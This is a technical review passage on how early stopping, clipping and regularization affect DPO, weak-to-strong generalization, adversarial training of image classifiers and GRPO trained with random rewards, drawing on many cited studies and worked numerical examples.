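The "only if" part is hard to reconcile with the result of Azar and colleagues. With unlimited labels, the DPO loss in this example is also lowest at 25%, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails. With a single label, they can disagree whether or not the condition holds, because DPO moves toward 100% while a reward model that stops at a finite difference leads to a less extreme value. Yang and colleagues do show that both methods can end with a policy that ranks two responses in the wrong order. Cho had similarly observed that DPO rewards improvement over the reference, not a correct ranking as such. Yang and colleagues add a constraint that favors a correct ranking and report better results on standard benchmarks.

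Whether stopping early helps in this example depends on the target. Suppose the only label favors the response that most people prefer. Three steps of gradient descent on the log-odds raise that response's probability from 10% to 26%, very close to π*, and it takes ten steps to get above 50%. Three steps are nearly perfect and ten are too many if the KL-regularized objective is the right standard. But if the designers mainly want the model to favor the response that people prefer, three steps are too few, because the model still favors the wrong one.

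## Weak-to-strong training: a student that does not fully fit its teacher

The labels used in DPO record choices that people were able to make. But people may be unable to judge the work of systems far more capable than themselves. For example, they might not be able to tell whether a huge, complicated program is safe to run. Their labels would then contain systematic mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) sets up a version of this problem that researchers can study now, in which a small language model replaces the human supervisor and a larger model is trained on its labels.

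### How much of the gap the student recovers

Burns and colleagues trained the small model (the *teacher*) on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then trained a larger pretrained model (the *student*) on the teacher's labels alone. Training the larger model on correct labels instead gave a ceiling. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

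PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

In one image-classification test, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 60.7%, and the same student model trained on correct labels 63.7%. The student recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 percentage points between the teacher and the model trained on correct labels, a PGR of about 58%. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its teacher.

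The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles, and the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students beat their teachers in almost every case, an effect called *weak-to-strong generalization*. For the largest students, PGR was often above 50% on the language tasks but usually only about 10% on reward modeling.

The training loss is lowest when the student's predictions equal the teacher's. With unlimited examples and a student that can represent the teacher, the exact solution is therefore a copy of the teacher, mistakes included, and PGR is zero. A student that beats its teacher has not reached that solution, because training stopped too early, there were too few examples, or the student couldn't represent the teacher's mistakes.

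### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

The student's accuracy, measured against the correct labels, usually rose throughout training when the student was only slightly larger than the teacher, but often rose and then fell when it was much larger. On reward modeling, the fall began well before the end of the first epoch, so repeated training on the same labels can't be the cause, as with DPO's early peak. The student must have learned a pattern in the teacher's mistakes that carried over to new examples.

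On the language tasks, stopping training at the step that scored best on the correct labels raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stopping at the step that scored best on the teacher's labels for held-out examples raised it by only about 5. On reward modeling, stopping by the correct labels raised PGR by about 5 points. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be high partly by chance.

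Burns and colleagues describe using correct labels to decide when to stop training as cheating. In the problem they want to solve, nobody has correct labels, and anyone who had plenty of them could train on them directly. The teacher's labels are always available, but the student's agreement with them can keep rising while it copies the teacher's mistakes. The 15 points therefore measure the harm from fitting the teacher's labels too closely, but don't provide a way to avoid it.

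### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also changed the objective. Let p be the student's probability that an answer is correct and q the teacher's. Let h be the student's own verdict, which is 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The *confidence loss* is

(1 − α) CE(p, q) + α CE(p, h),

where CE(p, q) = −q log p − (1−q) log(1−p) is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. This equals the cross-entropy with a blended label, (1−α)q + αh. The threshold is set so that half the predictions in each batch exceed it. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

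Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct and the student gives it 70%. The ordinary loss pulls the student down toward 20%. If α is 0.75 and the threshold is near 0.5, the student's 70% is rounded up to 1 and the blended label is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Training then moves the student up toward 80%, further from the teacher.

Once α exceeds 0.5, the blended label is always on the student's side of 0.5, even if the teacher is certain of the opposite. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. After that, the teacher's label on an example can't by itself reverse the student's answer to it, although training on other examples still can. The loss tends to preserve the student's early answers, much as stopping training would, but it lets training continue.

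With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than the ordinary loss for smaller students. The student's agreement with the teacher decreased mainly on examples the teacher got wrong.

The confidence loss also reduced the gain from early stopping. For large gaps between teacher and student, choosing the stopping point by correct labels instead of the teacher's labels raised PGR by about 15 points with the ordinary loss, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss therefore probably helps partly by making the student less likely to fit label errors, as early stopping does. This is unlikely to be its whole benefit, because if the 15-point gain applied to the pair with the smallest teacher and largest student, the ordinary loss with perfect stopping would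 reach a PGR of about 40%, half of what the confidence loss achieved. A direct test would compare the two losses on the same pairs of models, with each loss stopped at its own best step.

Burns and colleagues also tested more general regularizers: stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training) and low-rank updates. None brought a significant improvement, though the researchers did not tune them fully.

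### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Early stopping helps only if the student learns the task before it learns the teacher's mistakes. To test how much the kind of mistake matters, Burns and colleagues made artificial labels with the same error rate as the teacher's but different patterns of error. When they flipped labels at random, the student often improved throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the student overfitted much faster than it did with a real teacher's labels.

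The most extreme test added the teacher's answer to every prompt, so the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with the ordinary loss, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. This is a serious limitation because future models trained on huge amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the supervisor's mistakes.

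The result for random flips agrees with more recent work on image classifiers. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) found experimentally that large, deep networks reached their best test accuracy after memorizing all the noisy training labels, and that stopping early brought no visible benefit. Existing theory had reached the opposite conclusion for shallow networks. Memorizing a random label may do little harm beyond that one example, whereas a network that learns a predictable mistake repeats it on every new input that fits the pattern.

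### Why a stopped student can win

The two-weight least-squares example shows how a student can filter out its teacher's errors. With the same loss as before, a student that starts from zero and takes ten steps moves all the way to the teacher's first weight but only 9.6% of the way to the second. The teacher labels unlimited inputs, so the exact solution always matches the teacher. Each teacher in the table has the same squared weight error, 0.09.

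| True weights | Teacher | Student after ten steps | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.3) | (1, 0.03) | 0.001 |
| (1, 0) | (0.7, 0) | (0.7, 0) | 0.090 |
| (1, 0.3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.090 |
| (1, 0.3) | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0.06) | 0.059 |

Stopping removes nearly all of an error in the slow direction but none of an error in the fast one, and it can't restore a weight that the teacher lacks. In the last row, the teacher doubles the second weight, which partly offsets the student's shrinkage. The student therefore ends up with a smaller error than the 0.074 it would have with a perfect teacher.

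Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that this kind of filtering can produce large gains. They studied two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. The teacher has few units but has trained on unlimited correct data, so its weights are the best possible for those units. The student has far more units, starts with its trainable weights at zero and trains on unlimited inputs that the teacher has labeled. It would reproduce the teacher if trained to convergence, so training must stop early.

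If the teacher's error is ε, on a scale where the true function has size 1, a student whose training stops at the right time can have an error of about ε^1.49 in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In a linear version, the error can be about ε². Medvedev and colleagues also proved that the student can't do better than about ε² in their setting. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which these rates leave out, a teacher error of 0.01 could become about 0.001 in the ReLU case, and 0.0001 at best.

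In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) closed the gap between 1.49 and 2 for ReLU networks, under a simplifying assumption about the random features and for a true function made of a single kind of wave on a sphere. They also analyzed other stopping times and more complicated functions, for which the improvement can be smaller than quadratic or disappear. A student that stops too early misses part of the true function, and one that stops too late copies the teacher's remaining error.

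Only the second layer of these networks is trained, so the problem is still a form of least squares. A ridge penalty should therefore filter the teacher's errors in roughly the same way as early stopping.

### When the teacher leaves room for more regularization

Moniri and Hassani (2025) studied such a penalty in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their teacher and student both use ridge regression, on inputs that vary equally in all directions. The best penalty for the teacher equals the noise variance times the ratio of features to training examples. If the teacher uses that penalty or a larger one, the student cannot outperform the teacher. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the student can do better by adding the regularization the teacher lacks.

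This is because the teacher's shrinkage and the student's shrinkage multiply. Suppose a weight has a true value of 0.3 and an exact fit estimates it with variance 1. Keeping 8.3% of the exact fit gives the lowest expected error, 0.083. If the teacher keeps all of the exact fit, its expected error is 1, and a student that keeps 8.3% of the teacher's weight reduces the error to 0.083. But if the teacher has already shrunk its estimate by the right amount, any further shrinkage by the student increases the error.

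Whether the student outperforms its teacher also depends on how many examples it has. With more examples than features, a student of an under-regularized teacher always outperforms it for some range of small penalties. With fewer examples than features, the student has already lost some of the teacher's information. It can then outperform the teacher only if a further condition holds and its penalty is neither too small nor too large.

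This seems to conflict with Medvedev and colleagues' finding that a student can outperform an optimally trained teacher. But that teacher's error comes from having too few units, and the student has different units, so it shrinks different directions. Moniri and Hassani found something similar when they gave the student a penalty that treats directions differently. If this penalty suits the task better than the teacher's uniform one, the student can outperform even a teacher with the best uniform penalty.

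### Students that win without stopping

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) goes beyond models that are linear in their trained weights. Its artificial inputs contain noise and either easy signals, hard signals or both. A linear teacher can learn the easy signals but not the hard ones, which appear with either a plus or a minus sign and so cancel out in a linear model. In the experiment, 40% of inputs have only easy signals, 30% only hard ones and 30% both. The teacher guesses on inputs with only hard signals, so its accuracy is about 85%. It labels inputs with both kinds correctly because of their easy signals, and the student, a network with ReLU units, can learn the hard signals from those inputs.

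Oh and colleagues proved that, when examples are plentiful, there is an early stopping time at which the student agrees with every correct label in its training data and disagrees with every wrong one. Its error on new inputs is then close to zero, although its training loss is still large. The proof doesn't cover training after that point. In their experiment with 20,000 examples, the student reached nearly perfect test accuracy and then got worse as it fitted more of the training labels. Their explanation is that correct labels produce smaller and smaller updates once the student fits them, so the wrong labels dominate the updates and the student unlearns the hard signals.

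Stopping early wasn't necessary with less data. A student with 2,000 examples beat its teacher even after long training, while one with 75 fitted every label and did no better than the teacher. Oh and colleagues proved that both outcomes can occur when data are scarce, depending on the number of examples. They saw a similar pattern on modified images of handwritten digits, with training always lasting 300 epochs. The student was 1.4 points behind the teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points ahead with 1,000 and only 0.7 points ahead with 2,500. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points between runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.

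In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) removed all the student's other advantages. Their teacher and student are linear regressions with the same features, and both fit their data exactly, without a penalty or early stopping. The student can still outperform the teacher if the number of teacher-labeled examples is in the right range. It learns too little of the signal from too few examples and picks up the teacher's noise from too many. In the terms used for the other cases, the solver gap is zero and the sampling gap is negative, because the exact solution on a finite sample beats the one on unlimited data. They note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in language models, where adding teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

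These results make it less likely that early stopping explains all of weak-to-strong generalization. Even without early stopping, the students that Burns and colleagues trained beat their teachers, and larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. Early stopping added to this benefit, which probably existed because the finite data and the student's pretraining made the mistakes hard to fit.

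Pretraining may give another reason to stop training early. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a training procedure with early stopping can draw out the feature a task needs while preserving features the student learned for other tasks. The weak teacher never had those other features, so its labels could not restore them if training erased them.

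### Which errors the student inherits

For linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes more precisely which of a teacher's errors reach the student. The student copies the teacher's error in full in the directions it learns and strongly damps it in the directions it barely learns, as in the two-weight example. Signals that the teacher cannot represent limit how well the student can do, even if the student could have learned them from correct labels.

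*ErrOPD* (2026) studies on-policy distillation of language models, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives them. Within 42 steps, students that already made a particular error in at least 0.11% of their samples were making it at least half as often as the teacher. A student that did not make the error at the start did not pick it up. Limited sampling protects the student because the student gets little direct training on answers it almost never writes. The protection is incomplete because the student uses the same parameters for different answers. In one constructed case, training that corrected a common mistake also passed on a rare one.

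Another approach is to filter the weak labels. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels on which the teacher was most confident, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a network to predict from a model's internal activations whether a weak label is reliable. Such a filter can remove mistakes at any stage of training, while early stopping removes only those that the student would learn late.

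*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the most general account. It studies how to choose among several weak supervisors, assuming squared error and a student that is linear in its labels, which includes ridge regression and gradient descent stopped after a fixed number of steps. If the student finds the best fit its features allow, its expected squared error is the part of the true function that the features can't express, plus the part of the supervisor's error that they can. In one example, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 if the supervisor's largest error lies outside the student's features, and 6 if it doesn't. Choosing supervisors by accuracy alone can therefore be a poor rule.

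Li and Cai also proved that unlabeled data can't settle the choice. They constructed two possible truths that fit the same inputs, supervisors and students. Under one, training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3, and under the other it raises the error by 1. The missing information can be small, however. The difference in squared error between two candidate students a and b is

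E[a²] − E[b²] − 2E[f(a − b)],

where f is the true function. Only the last term requires correct labels, and it is a single average.

The same algebra applies to two checkpoints of one student, so choosing when to stop training in this setting requires some correct labels, but perhaps far fewer than the training itself. A small set of answers that experts had checked at great expense might be enough, though no such set would exist for tasks that no expert can check.

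## Adversarial training: early stopping against better losses

Image classification has plenty of correct labels, so researchers can measure the target directly and see the effect of early stopping. Even so, many credited a new loss with an improvement that came largely from when they stopped training.

### A search inside a fit

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then fail on a copy whose pixels differ too little for a person to notice. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training on the worst small change to each image. For a network f with parameters θ, images x_i with labels y_i and a classification loss ℓ, the objective is

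min_θ Σ_i max_δ ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i), where no entry of δ is larger than ε in absolute value.

The inner maximization searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization fits the network to the altered images. A common limit is ε = 8/255, which lets each color value move by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Robust error* is the share of test images the network gets wrong after such a search, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right.

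For a linear classifier with two classes, one step along the sign of the gradient solves the inner search exactly. The worst change moves every pixel value by ε against the true class, which lowers that class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the absolute weights add up to 20 and ε is 0.03, the score drops by 0.6.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, and finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Researchers therefore approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random change and repeats

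δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇_x ℓ), −ε, ε),

typically ten times. Here α is the step size, and clipping pulls any value beyond the limit back to it. Adversarial training thus contains two inexact solvers, since the inner search can miss the worst change and the outer fit can stop early.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a large network this way for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error reached 43.2% shortly after the first cut and then rose to 51.4% by the end, although the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They call this *robust overfitting*. Error on unaltered test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so the problem would not have shown up in ordinary accuracy.

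The rise was larger on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, where Rice and colleagues continued training two publicly released models. Robust error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5% with ε = 4/255, and from 63.0% to 94.8% with a limit on the total squared change. Error on unaltered images also rose, by 13.5 and 23.1 points respectively.

The training and test figures come from the same kind of search, so a weak search alone can't explain why one improved while the other got worse. The main problem seems to be the sampling gap. Theory supports this. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that robust learning can require far more labeled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models.

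Choosing a stopping point is easy here, unlike in weak-to-strong training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. On a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint of the whole run. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't remove the need to stop early. Larger networks had lower robust error, but it still rose late in training.

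### The credit given to TRADES

In 2019 Zhang, Yu and colleagues had introduced a different loss, TRADES:

ℓ(f(x), y) + β max_δ KL(f(x + δ), f(x)).

The first term trains the network to classify the unaltered image correctly. The second penalizes any change in the network's predictions when the image changes, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which other researchers generally considered a substantial improvement over plain PGD training.

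Rice and colleagues trained with both losses to the end and also recorded the best checkpoint for each. The table gives robust errors under their own version of the PGD search.

| Loss | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

Early stopping lowers the error by 8.2 points for plain training and by 5.6 for TRADES. Changing the loss moves it by less than 2 points, and which loss wins depends on when training stops. (The published 43.4% came from a slightly weaker version of the search, under which early-stopped plain training had an error of 42.3%.)

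TRADES was already stopping early. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that the public TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and ended training at epoch 76. The original comparison therefore changed the loss and the stopping point together, which confounded their effects. All four combinations of loss and stopping point have been run, and the stopping point matters far more than the choice of loss.

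Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent improvements over plain PGD training. This shows that the earlier comparison hadn't isolated the effect of the TRADES loss, but it doesn't show that the loss has no effect. Their own comparison also varied weight decay, which was 2×10⁻⁴ in the public TRADES code they used and 5×10⁻⁴ in their plain training. Pang and colleagues tested both losses at both weight decays and selected checkpoints by robust accuracy. The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger standard test than PGD.

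| Loss | Weight decay 2×10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5×10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

TRADES beats plain training by 2.2 points with the weaker weight decay and by 1.6 with the stronger. But plain training with the stronger weight decay beats TRADES with the weaker one. Rice and colleagues had made roughly this last comparison, so weight decay probably confounded their correction, just as the stopping point had confounded the original claim.

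### Losses compared at matched stopping points

Gowal and colleagues applied the same stopping rule to every loss, keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set. Ten runs of plain adversarial training averaged 50.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and TRADES reached 51.9%. With 500,000 additional images, plain adversarial training reached 58.4% and TRADES 59.5%. The TRADES figures come from the better of two runs, which raises them slightly, but the gap without the additional images is nearly five standard deviations. TRADES therefore seems to have an advantage of about one point, though it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two points.

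When Gowal and colleagues raised ε by a fifth during plain training, robust accuracy reached 51.8%, almost the same as with TRADES. The benefit of TRADES may therefore come less from its formula than from giving robustness more weight relative to ordinary accuracy. With the additional images, though, the larger ε closed only about a third of the gap between plain training and TRADES. A later loss, MART, matched TRADES on the original data, but with the additional images it did slightly worse than plain training.

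*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) makes a broader comparison across 40 pretrained networks and six small data sets, with settings tuned separately for each combination. TRADES did better than plain adversarial training overall, most clearly in large networks, but the two were about equal in attention-based networks. Eight of the nine best combinations, three from each of three size classes, used TRADES. These results show that TRADES holds up under careful tuning, but they are less direct evidence about early stopping because the runs lasted a fixed number of epochs.

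### Substitutes for early stopping

In least squares, a ridge penalty has nearly the same effect as stopping early. Rice and colleagues tested whether explicit methods could also replace early stopping in adversarial training, using a smaller network and tuning each method's strength. The methods included cutout, which masks part of each image, mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and a semi-supervised method, which adds 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier.

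| Method | Robust error at the end | Robust error at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Semi-supervised data | 47.1% | 40.2% |

For early stopping, the first column gives the error of the checkpoint chosen on the validation images. None of the other methods had a lower error at the end of training. Weight penalties either failed to prevent overfitting or were so strong that the network fitted poorly. Early stopping must therefore have an effect here that a uniform penalty on the weights does not.

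The semi-supervised data were a partial exception. By the end of training, robust error varied by several points between epochs, and its average was no better than with early stopping alone. But choosing a good epoch reduced it to 40.2%, the only large improvement on early stopping in these tests. More data reduce the sampling gap directly, so this result fits the view that the sampling gap is the main problem.

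Pang and colleagues show that weight penalties still help when training also stops early. They also point out that Rice and colleagues had tried only weight decay values a factor of ten apart, a spacing too coarse to reveal differences between commonly used settings.

Weight averaging is closer to a substitute for early stopping. It evaluates a running average of the network's weights over many steps instead of the latest weights. Gowal and colleagues found that it raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points, slightly more than TRADES did, and kept that accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, report a larger gain on a smaller network, from 44.3% to 50.5%, even though they chose both checkpoints using validation images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes early stopping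 and weight averaging as only partial remedies.

### What causes the late rise

Researchers have proposed several causes of robust overfitting but haven't settled on one. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to excessive memorization of labels that put all the probability on a single class. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports that removing altered images with a small loss from the training data eliminated robust overfitting, but removing those with a large loss did not. The paper proposes that some altered images become too easy as the network grows more robust, and that training on them eventually does harm.

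This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes what the network trains on. But the network already fits the images with a small loss well, so leaving them out also stops it from fitting them more closely, much as early stopping would. The result may therefore show another way to stop fitting rather than the underlying cause of overfitting. *On robust overfitting* (2023) notes a competing explanation, in which images with a large loss are the cause.

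There is also a theoretical account, which *PRBench* (2025) calls notable. The worst change to an image can switch abruptly as the weights move, so the inner maximum can have kinks even where the underlying loss is smooth. In the theory, these kinks add a term to the difference between training and test performance. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead examines which features the network uses for each class. It also reports that robust overfitting is much milder at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255, which would fit the theory, since a smaller search region leaves less room for abrupt switches.

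### Errors in the inner search

Stopping the inner search early has a different effect from stopping the outer fit early. When Pang and colleagues cut the search short during training, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.5% to as much as 86.6%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to about 46%. Robustness falls because a shorter search produces easier altered images, which make training more like ordinary classification.

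A fast search can still be good enough with other safeguards. Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods on the same network, most of them with a single search step. The simplest reached 37.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best, which add better starting points or extra regularization, reached about 50% and trained in less than half the time of multi-step PGD with weight averaging, which reached 50.5%. The inexact search saves computation here but doesn't improve robustness. Single-step training can also collapse abruptly, after which the network withstands the attack it trained on but almost no stronger ones.

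TRADES can fail in a similar way. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that differed only in the random seed. One had a robust accuracy of 24.4% under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. The second network's loss had become so rugged that gradient steps could no longer find the worst changes to the input, although those changes still existed. This happened in seven of ten runs at β = 3 and in none at β = 6 with the other settings unchanged. In such a run, the outer fit exploits the inner solver's mistakes. If validation relies on the same kind of search, its score improves because the search misses the worst changes.

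### Robust training in 2025 and 2026

Robust accuracy has risen a lot since 2020, when the best model from Rice and colleagues scored 53.4% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best of 98 comparable models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had reached 75.3%, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 points across the 96 models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

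Larger networks and more data, especially high-quality synthetic images, have contributed to progress in adversarial robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work that puts the ceiling for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 near 90%, partly because some altered images also fool people.

The leaderboard doesn't isolate how much of the gain came from better losses. Pan and Yao point out that its entries also differ in network design, training schedule and data, and that leading models use up to hundreds of millions of synthetic images, some of which may closely resemble the test set. Their benchmark fixes all three, but it covers mainly fast training methods and doesn't include TRADES.

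## Clipped policy updates: gains from random rewards

Much of the improvement that researchers attributed to new adversarial losses came from when they stopped training. Reinforcement learning has a more extreme case, in which the objective contributed nothing to the improvement. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised a language model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points even though a coin flip decided every reward. A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so the explanation must lie in the algorithm, the model or the test.

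### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

For a prompt x, a policy's expected reward is J = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y). Its gradient, the *policy gradient*, is

∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)],

where the expectation is over responses that the policy writes itself. An algorithm that follows this gradient samples some responses and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, because probabilities always add up to one, but it makes the estimate less noisy. Researchers call the adjusted reward the *advantage*, A.

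GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) computes each response's advantage by taking its reward, subtracting the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one response out of four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

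Writing responses takes much longer than updating the model, so GRPO and PPO make several updates with each batch. After the first update, the policy differs from π_old, the policy that wrote the responses. The algorithms correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability under π_old. The correction becomes unreliable when ρ is far from 1, so they clip it. For each token they maximize

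min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A),

where clip moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 gets no further push upward once it passes 0.6, and no further push downward once it falls below 0.4. The price of this caution is bias, since the clipped formula's gradient is no longer ∇J on average.

### What clipping does to a coin flip

If a coin flip decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so every policy maximizes the exact objective. The advantage A has a mean of zero and doesn't depend on what the response contains. Without clipping, the average gradient is therefore E[A] × E[∇ρ], which is zero, though each batch still moves the policy toward the responses rewarded by chance.

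Clipping changes this. Suppose A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and earlier updates have raised a token's ratio to 1.3. When A is +1, clipping cancels the push upward. When A is −1, the push downward remains, so on average the token's probability falls. At a ratio of 0.7 the opposite happens. Shao and colleagues derived the average gradient for the general case:

- μ∇ρ if ρ is below 1−ε
- 0 if ρ is between the limits
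- −μ∇ρ if ρ is above 1+ε

Here μ is half the average size of the advantage, or about 0.48 for groups of 16. Clipping thus pulls a token back toward its old probability once it has left the range.

The limits are proportional to the old probability, so likely tokens have more room to move. For ε = 0.2 they are:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
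| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

A token with probability 0.8 can rise by 0.16 before clipping starts to pull it down, while one with probability 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. A token with probability above 0.83 can never reach its upper limit, so clipping can only pull it up. Shao and colleagues think that this bias gradually concentrates the policy on what it already tends to write.

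In the 2025 blog post *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested for the bias without language, using a policy that chose between two actions with the same average reward. Under GRPO, the policy drifted toward whichever action had been more likely at the start, but under the plain policy gradient it did not. They attribute the drift to both clipping and GRPO's normalization. With a coin-flip reward, though, normalization alone can't bias the average gradient, because the normalized advantage still averages zero and doesn't depend on the response.

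### Five rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to check the final answer. They replaced this check with progressively worse rewards and kept everything else the same. For each batch, they sampled 16 responses to each of 64 problems and made eight GRPO updates. They left out the KL penalty, which rules out a separate bias in GRPO's estimate of that penalty.

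The model began with an accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The table shows its gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that was the model's most common one | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
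| Format | Any answer inside a box command | 13.8 |

Only the random reward isolates the solver's effect, because with the incorrect and format rewards, the exact objective favors some policies over others. The incorrect reward still contains information, since many of the wrong labels are close to the right value and a response must state a clear final answer to match one. The format reward also favors finished answers.

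Random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001 all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 groups in a batch contains any reward, so nearly all the data have no effect. A probability of zero produced no gain, as expected.

Results for other models were much weaker. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under every reward except the random one. Two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI improved significantly only with correct rewards. Spurious rewards made little difference to the performance of Meta's Llama models or made it worse.

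Shao and colleagues trace part of the difference to what they call *code reasoning*. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict its output. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, which accounts for roughly half the gain.

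Shao and colleagues got a larger estimate from an intervention. Making every response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered an instruction-tuned Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Amplifying a model's habits therefore helps only if those habits make it more accurate. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its responses but was right about half as often with code as without it.

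### Four explanations and their tests

Code reasoning describes what changed in the model, but it doesn't explain why a coin flip would change it, or whether better reasoning or better recall produced the gain. The explanations that researchers have proposed make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Clipping bias | The gain disappears without clipping |
| Memorized test problems | The gain disappears on problems the model has never seen |
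| A starting score that is too low | The gain shrinks if the untrained model gets a better prompt |
| Reward misalignment | Models that are already accurate gain more |

They can also be true together. Clipping could sharpen the policy while memorization makes the sharpened answers correct.

### Runs without clipping

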